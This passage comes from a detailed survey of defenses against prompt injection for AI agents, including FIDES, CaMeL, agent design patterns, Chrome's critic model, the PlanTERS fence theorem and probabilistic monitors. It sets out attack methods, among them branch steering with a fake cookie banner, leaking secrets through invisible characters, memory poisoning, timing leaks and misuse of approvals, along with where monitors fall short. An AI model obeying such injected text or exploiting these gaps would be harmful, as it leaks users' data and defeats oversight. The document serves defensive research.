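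Many real products ask the user to approve consequential actions, so Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing a protected agent with one that can do anything without permission. They instead counted the tasks each agent could finish without any approval. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. Adding labels and asking only when a call broke the policy raised the share to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. This comparison is fairer for a product that already asks for approval, but a developer whose agent currently acts alone would still see it finish fewer tasks on its own.

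In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured token use on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Their version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it reran the planner at every step with the full history. The difference is probably smaller for an email assistant, since OSWorld plans average about 41 tool calls and AgentDojo plans about five.

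### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to restrict an agent, each of which leaves an attacker with different options. The six include the dual-LLM pattern and the use of programs like those CaMeL generates.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
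| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text for a model with tools | Corrupt the values it returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt the values in the program |
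| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

In the map-reduce pattern, an agent looking for this month's invoices might run a separate model on each file to check whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a malicious file onto the list, but could do the same by submitting a fake invoice. Context minimization is meant to counter malicious prompts from the user. If a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount, the software can turn the request into a database query, delete the customer's words, and have the model present only the results.

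For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the plan-then-execute, code-then-execute or dual LLM designs. They expect little loss of usefulness because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. The AgentDojo figures support this for workspace tasks, since the data affects the choice or order of actions in only 5% of them. The figures do not support it for banking tasks.

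They also give an example of an attack that none of these three patterns fully prevents. A user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, using other recent emails. A hidden instruction could make the assistant look up additional secrets and encode them in the reply with invisible characters, while still following the exact sequence of actions the user requested. Stopping this requires a policy on who may read the reply, like the one in the CaMeL example.

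### Agents that operate a screen

Policies are easier to write for a mail tool, which has a recipient field to check, than for an agent that uses a mouse and keyboard. The same click might send a message, delete a file or do nothing, depending on what is on the screen.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program with branches for the situations it expects. A quarantined vision model finds buttons and describes the screen. Another quarantined model checks whether the description matches a prediction, such as that a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch. The programs average 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo, and about half of each program consists of branches that don't run.

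The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. This figure is based on the 109 tasks that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defense. The protected agent solved 62 of them within five attempts and 31 with a single attempt.

An attacker can't add a step to these programs but may be able to choose which existing steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The program contains a step for closing cookie banners, the vision model returns the position of the fake banner, and clicking there takes the agent to the attacker's website.

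The team tried two defenses. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code exposed simple advertisements, but not advertisements whose code also imitated a cookie banner. A second vision model that checked the answer either missed attacks or blocked too many legitimate actions. The team had also left out CaMeL's label policies, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. Its agent therefore lacked the check that kept the account number from being sent out in the email example.

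### What Microsoft and Google have released

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Its main example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker posts a report that tells the agent to read a file of secrets and publish the contents in a comment.

1. The agent reads the report, and the software marks its context as untrusted.
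2. The agent obeys and reads the file. The software allows this but marks the context as private.
3. The agent tries to post the comment. The posting tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the call and can ask the user about it.

Agent Framework treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public by default, so a developer who forgets a label loses the protection for that source. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be stricter.

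Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for the technique in GitHub's command-line coding agent, though this support doesn't yet cover all tools. GitHub's tool server labels content from private repositories as trusted. An attacker's text copied into a private repository would presumably get that label too.

Labels can also prevent accidental leaks. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't answer Marco without approval. A filter that looks for malicious instructions wouldn't prevent this leak, because the emails contain none.

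Google takes a different approach in Chrome, where a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action the browser agent proposes (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). The critic receives information about the action but not the web page. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says that CaMeL partly inspired this design.

Chrome's agent doesn't have CaMeL's guarantee, because its planner reads web pages and a model, the critic, decides whether each action fits the user's goal. An attacker who controls the planner could make it propose an action that the critic would accept as reasonable. Chrome also has fixed rules, including one that limits the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, so that it can't hide secrets in a link. It restricts which sites the agent may read and which it may act on, though according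 to Parker, the first version tracked only the sites it may act on.

### False answers and corrupted values

An email can make the quarantined model give a false answer that passes every check, and the meeting program would then accept the wrong time. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes a quarantined model write an empty summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that sends the user's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who can add a calendar entry can't change the recipient but can rewrite the whole message.

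Developers can require trusted sources for the values that matter most. FIDES, for example, can require that a message's recipient come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message. An agent that pays invoices could take account numbers only from the user's address book. This works for values that software can look up, but not for judgments such as whether a summary is fair.

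Dongol points out that a corrupted answer may depend on everything the quarantined model received with the question, including secrets. Giving the model only the email when asking about the proposed time is therefore safer, even if adding the user's notes might make the answer more accurate.

### Timing and the order of calls

Labels track data, but an observer can infer some information that the labels don't track. Explicit secrecy ignores the agent's choice of path, and the guarantee of Costa and colleagues also excludes timing and the size of network messages.

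In an example from Dongol, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and the software allows one message with that text. Before the agent sends the reply, an injected instruction leads it to try to send a private value. The software blocks the attempt unless the value is identical to the approved reply. If it is, the message goes out early, and the software then blocks the planned one.

The attacker receives the same single message in both cases, so they can't learn anything about the private value from its content. But someone who measures when the message arrives can tell whether the two texts match. Sending all replies at fixed times might hide the difference in timing, though it would make the assistant slower.

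### Tiring approval requests

Many of these agents ask the user to approve calls that break the policy. Kolluri and colleagues, like Meta, worry that users will approve calls carelessly, but they assume in their experiments that a human would stop any harmful call, so the results don't show how safe the agent is with a tired user.

In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, but the software records only that the agent may send one message. An injected instruction makes the agent use this permission to send private data, and the software then blocks the reply the user wanted. Tying the approval to the exact recipient and text prevents this leak.

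Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, reduces approval requests by telling the planner the policies and requiring it to justify opening a variable. With o4-mini, the approvals needed across AgentDojo's completed tasks fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while the completion rate fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. The agent then treats the email as trusted, including any instruction the user overlooked. Approving each action separately would give the user more chances to notice a strange one, but the user might have less patience for each request.

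### Uncertain labels

Sometimes the software can't determine the correct label. For example, a program that detects confidential text may only be able to estimate that a message is probably harmless. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows why a simple cutoff can fail. Suppose a detector gives one message a 45% chance of being confidential and another a 25% chance, and the agent is about to send out text based on both. If the cutoff is 50% for each message, the software would label both harmless.

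If the two chances were independent, the probability that at least one message is confidential would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 45% + 25% = 70%. The team's runtime monitor computes this kind of upper bound over the agent's whole history and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

The bound holds only if attackers can't make the detector fail more often than it did in testing. That is a strong assumption for text an attacker wrote, given how easily Nasr and colleagues got past detectors. It is more reasonable for the user's own documents.

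### When the next step is in the email

Some tasks can't be planned without reading untrusted text. If the user says, "Do what Dana's email asks", CaMeL's planner can't write the steps because they depend on what the email says. FIDES can open the email, but its policy will then block most of what Dana asks for.

Tasks often depend less on untrusted text than they seem to. Foerster and colleagues found that planners could anticipate many of the situations an agent meets on a screen. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent comments on posts or votes for them on copies of Reddit and GitLab. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. These tasks suit the design well, though, because an agent can vote for a post without reading it.

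For Dana's email, the developer could offer a short menu of actions, such as sending the agenda, proposing a time or declining. A quarantined model would read the email and choose one, and the planner's program would carry it out. A malicious email could trigger any action on the menu, so the menu should contain only actions the user would be willing to let any sender trigger.

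## What has been proved about whole agents

An agent that combines a menu of actions, a permission check and an approval step can leak data even if each works as designed. Dongol therefore proves theorems about whole agents in PlanTERS, a framework published in November 2026 for plan-then-execute agents, which fix their sequence of tool calls before reading any untrusted content. The theorems cover the plan, the model that may depart from it, and the runtime monitor, the trusted software that allows or denies each action.

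### Comparing an agent with a copy that ignores injections

Dongol judges an agent against a reference agent. Both run the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content, the user's secrets differ, and the attacker sees different results. The agent is relatively secure if, for all secrets σ₁ and σ₂,

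the attacker can tell σ₁ from σ₂ in the agent ⇒ the attacker can tell σ₁ from σ₂ in the reference agent.

Noninterference would forbid both agents to leak anything. Relative security accepts whatever the task itself reveals and rejects only what an injection adds.

In an example called Meeting Reply, an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. This assistant is relatively secure, because an attacker who writes "send your calendar" learns only what the reference agent would have revealed in response to a genuine request.

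In Reset Code, the assistant also holds a private reset code, and the attacker asks for that too in the email. No email can make the reference agent send the code, so the attacker can tell two codes apart only in the real agent, which is therefore not relatively secure.

Relative security is weaker than it looks because the reference agent may receive a different email from the real one. Suppose an assistant's job is to say whether a four-digit PIN in an email matches the user's PIN, and an injection makes it send the whole PIN instead. If the reference agent's email guesses 1234, its answer differs between a user whose PIN is 1234 and one whose PIN is 5678, and a suitable guess exists for any two PINs. Relative security therefore accepts the leak, although the attacker learned from one email what could otherwise take thousands of guesses. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative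 security, which rejects this assistant because the reference agent's email may depend on the attacker's email but not on the secrets.

Relative security also makes it easier to limit what an agent reveals in total. If a developer shows that the reference agent reveals at most whether the proposed time is free, an agent that is secure relative to it reveals no more than that. The developer can check this limit without considering injections, because the reference agent ignores them.

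### Three places for a fence

A monitor can protect secrets by taking tools away from an agent partway through a run. Dongol calls this a fence, a term from processor design. Some processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early, and a fence makes them wait. Researchers first developed relative security for these processors, after the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited the early work.

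In a processor, the fence can go just before the code that would leak. An agent's fence has to come earlier, because an injected instruction adds its own leaking call, which the model may make at any time after reading the email. Dongol compares three plans that lock the send tool at different points.

| Plan | Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | read the email, read a secret, lock | the secret |
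| Middle Fence | read the email, lock, read a secret | private data already in the agent's memory |
| Early Fence | lock, then read the email | nothing |

### The fence theorem

The fence theorem extends this idea to every plan. Suppose the monitor revokes a chosen set of tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. The agent is then relatively secure under these conditions:

- The set includes every tool that an injected instruction can call.
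- No later input from a trusted source gives those tools back.
- Each injected instruction that the model obeys produces a single call, not a whole program.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing of its obedience can't depend on the user's secrets or the monitor's responses.
- The run eventually ends.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages they receive, but not their timing.

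The theorem doesn't limit which texts the model treats as instructions or which secrets it tries to send. If the secrets don't affect which steps the plan takes, the theorem also holds against an attacker who can observe timing.

The first part of the proof shows that the agent differs from the reference agent only by making extra requests, and only after reading untrusted content. The second part shows that from then on the monitor denies every extra request without changing its own state or causing any effect the attacker can see. The reference agent can wait during an extra request, and then both agents take the same next step of the plan. Dongol proves the two parts separately, so one proof about a monitor covers every plan.

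An assistant that handles one email after another needs its tools restored after each one. If the monitor restores them while the previous email is still in the model's context, that email can trigger a leak. The monitor can safely restore them once the software has cleared the context by starting a fresh session. For an assistant that never stops, the theorem also requires that the model can't follow injected instructions forever without returning to the plan.

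The theorem concerns a mathematical description of an agent, and real software has to match it in seven ways:

1. A trusted program runs the plan.
2. Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor.
3. Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
4. Denied requests have no effect that the attacker can see.
5. The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
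6. A fresh session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content.
7. The attacker can't write to the sources that the agent trusts.

SpAIware, a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, shows how a system can break the sixth assumption. A web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory, and each later conversation loaded that instruction. Dongol proves that a fence fails if it treats this memory as part of a fresh session. The guarantee holds again if the fence treats the memory as untrusted content.

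The fence suits an assistant that summarizes mail for its user, but not one that has to answer a stranger, because revoking the send tool also blocks the planned reply. A design like CaMeL avoids this by giving the model that reads the email no tools. The attacker can then corrupt only that model's answers, but the fence theorem doesn't cover this kind of injection.

### Approvals and timing

User approval lets an assistant reply after reading untrusted mail. In the Tool Approval example, each approval covers the next message, whatever it contains, so an injected instruction can use that approval to leak private data. In the Call Approval example, the user approves the exact text. The assistant still sends the approved replies and sends nothing else, provided that injected instructions are only for sending messages and the model can't follow them forever.

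Timing can still reveal whether the private data matches the approved text. If it does, the injected message goes out in place of the planned one, a step early. Call Approval is secure against what Dongol calls an event-level attacker, who sees only the contents and order of messages. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens, and so can tell whether the texts match.

The event-level definition misses some leaks because it compares two runs only if the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one read and the next. Suppose the monitor lets an agent fetch a newsletter but no other page, and an injection makes the agent fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and the attacker's page otherwise. A request then goes out only if the secret is 0. The event-level definition never compares these two runs, so it misses the leak, which the step-level definition detects.

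The proofs for the fence and for Call Approval don't depend on this gap. They match every run of the agent with a run of the reference agent in which the attacker sees exactly the same messages.

### Twenty-five verdicts

Dongol proves verdicts for 25 small example agents. Ten are secure and nine leak. The other six depend on what the attacker can see, how the model behaves or what injected programs can change. Eight of the ten secure verdicts, including the one for Meeting Reply, cover only the attack in the example, although the fence theorem extends two of the eight to other attacks. These are some of the other results:

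| Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The software marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it | leaks unless the model honors the marking |
| The monitor allows one message, which the plan sends before reading the email | secure |
| The monitor allows one message, and an injected call can use it first | leaks |
| CaMeL-style labels block any reply that draws on private notes | secure, but leaks if the attacker sees the blocked requests |
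| The same labels, with a plan that sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer | leaks |
| An injected program overwrites text that the plan later sends | leaks unless the software discards the program's changes |

The first result holds no matter how the software marks the text. If one model would follow an instruction in plain text, another could follow the marked version, and the framework lets the attacker choose how the model interprets text. A proof that marking works would therefore need an assumption about the weights.

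The theory and all the examples take up about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

### What a secure verdict leaves out

If an email makes the assistant delete the user's calendar, the attacker learns nothing, so the attack doesn't violate relative security. Dongol excludes such hijacking, planner mistakes, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

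The framework also excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no plan fixed in advance and so no reference agent to compare them with. Many current agents work this way, as does the planner in FIDES. Dongol does, however, model a check much like the one FIDES applies to tool calls.

A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, because neither the agent nor the reference agent can reveal anything. The developer has to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

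Removing a permission can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan includes sending a report to the attacker, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same report through a web request. The agent counts as secure because the reference agent reveals the report too. If the developer revokes the send tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the report, but the injected web request still does.

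### Adding up uncertain risks

The monitors in PlanTERS make exact decisions. Solko-Breslin and colleagues, whose June 2026 method handles detectors that may be wrong, give an example that shows how uncertainty builds up over several steps. An agent removes private details from file A, combines the result with file B and sends everything to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The message is sensitive if

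(A is sensitive and redaction fails) or B is sensitive.

If the three events are independent, the first part has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But the tool might fail only when file A is sensitive, which raises the first part to 10%. If those failures also never happen when file B is sensitive, the total is 30%. A monitor that blocks risks of 30% or more would allow the message at 27.2% but block it at 30%.

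Finding the exact worst case takes too long for a large task, since the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. So the team's monitor tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. The team proves that the resulting bound is never below the true worst case if the initial probabilities are right.

An engineer gets those probabilities by testing each tool on labeled examples and calculating an upper bound on its failure rate. As with the 3,000 clean tests of the email assistant, this bounds only the average failure rate, so the guarantee also needs the assumption that attackers can't affect when the tool fails.

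On two agent benchmarks, the monitor blocked every action whose worst-case risk was above the limit, as the theorem requires. At least 98% of the actions it blocked were above the limit. A method that assumed independence missed 40% of the risky actions in one of these tests. The monitor took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. However, the team generated the initial probabilities at random and excluded tasks that were too complex for an exact calculation. The results therefore show that the monitor combines probabilities well, but not whether real detectors supply good ones.

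The bound becomes less useful in long runs. If an agent combines 100 documents that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk that at least one is sensitive is 100%, because it might be that no two are ever sensitive together. If the documents were independent, the risk would be about 63%. The monitor would eventually block almost everything unless someone could specify how the risks are related.

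### Proving code safe before it runs

The monitor also needs a specification of what each command does to sensitive data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible to write in advance for agents that write their own scripts. In March 2026, researchers at Microsoft and several universities proposed that such agents write code in a form that another system can verify before the code runs.

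The proposal describes AI systems in general as AIOracles, which learn a model from data and then use it to answer prompts. A "creative" AIOracle writes the agent's code. A "boring" one tries to prove that running the code will comply with a written policy, and the agent runs the code only if the proof succeeds. For the email assistant, the code might be the short program that checks the calendar and sends one of two fixed replies. The boring AIOracle would prove that no branch uses the account number. This proof would cover the whole program before its first call, whereas CaMeL's interpreter checks each call when the program reaches it.

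Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the boring AIOracle can reject any program it can't prove safe. But the creative AIOracle has to write code with enough structure and documentation for a proof. Otherwise, a sound verifier will reject its work and the agent will get nothing done.

The policy also has to be defined precisely enough for a proof. The proposal splits an AI system's goals into helpfulness and harmlessness and includes a proof that separate components can handle them, with the caveat that no algorithm can define a correct or useful answer in general. For example, "the one after your current meeting" is a correct but useless answer to "What is my next meeting?"

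The guarantee depends on how the boring AIOracle works. If it is a language model that judges the code without a proof, an attacker might be able to deceive it. If it must produce a proof that conventional software checks, its mistakes can cause it to reject safe code but not to approve code that breaks the policy.

### Bugs in the enforcing software

All these guarantees also assume that the enforcing software is correct. The monitors in PlanTERS are short mathematical definitions, but a real monitor is a program that parses messages and uses third-party libraries. A bug in any of that code might let an attacker crash the monitor or get around it.

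Proofs about ordinary software used to take too much work for most projects. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. The proof took experts years, even though the kernel has only about 8,700 lines of code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The team automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are programs that run a library on many generated inputs and check for failures, into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the tests would not fail on any input of up to 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so a fuzz test can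 try only a tiny fraction of them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 programs that test a library. Each compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs apply to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux, so a developer who compiled the library for an Intel or ARM processor would need another proof. The proofs also cover only the ways the tests use the library.

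The proofs have about 180 million lines in total, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. No person could review that much, but according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), nobody has to, because a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes mistakes along the way. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

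Code outside a proof can still fail. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in the Lean language. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results of a test with 105 million runs. The tester found no memory errors in the application code but found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run.

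### Choosing what to prove

A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Suppose the email assistant's monitor checks that each recipient's address begins with "dana@example.com". It would accept "dana@example.com.attacker.net" and let the message go to the attacker, with no memory error. A proof that the monitor never crashes would not rule out this bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the unwritten rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

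In the same project with Theorem, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. This was possible because a precise standard already existed, whereas someone has to write one for an agent's policy.

AI can write specifications too, but a proof checker can't verify that they match what people want. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a system had to formalize a false claim, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the correct answer is 45. The system added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true. In another study they cite, an AI agent produced Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

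The description of the program can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to model a particular implementation of Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, it mostly reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model mechanically, with rules that people can verify once and reuse.

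Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports a similar division of labor. Claude could produce proofs with little human involvement, but writing the "trusted base" the proofs relied on was harder. The work was still useful because it showed that one of the company's protocols had a slightly weaker privacy property than the company had claimed.

PlanTERS relies on this division. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, Isabelle checked the proofs, and Dongol compared every definition and theorem in the paper with its formal version. That comparison can confirm that the formal definition of relative security matches the one in the paper, but not that the definition is strong enough for a particular assistant. It is too weak for the assistant that checks PINs.
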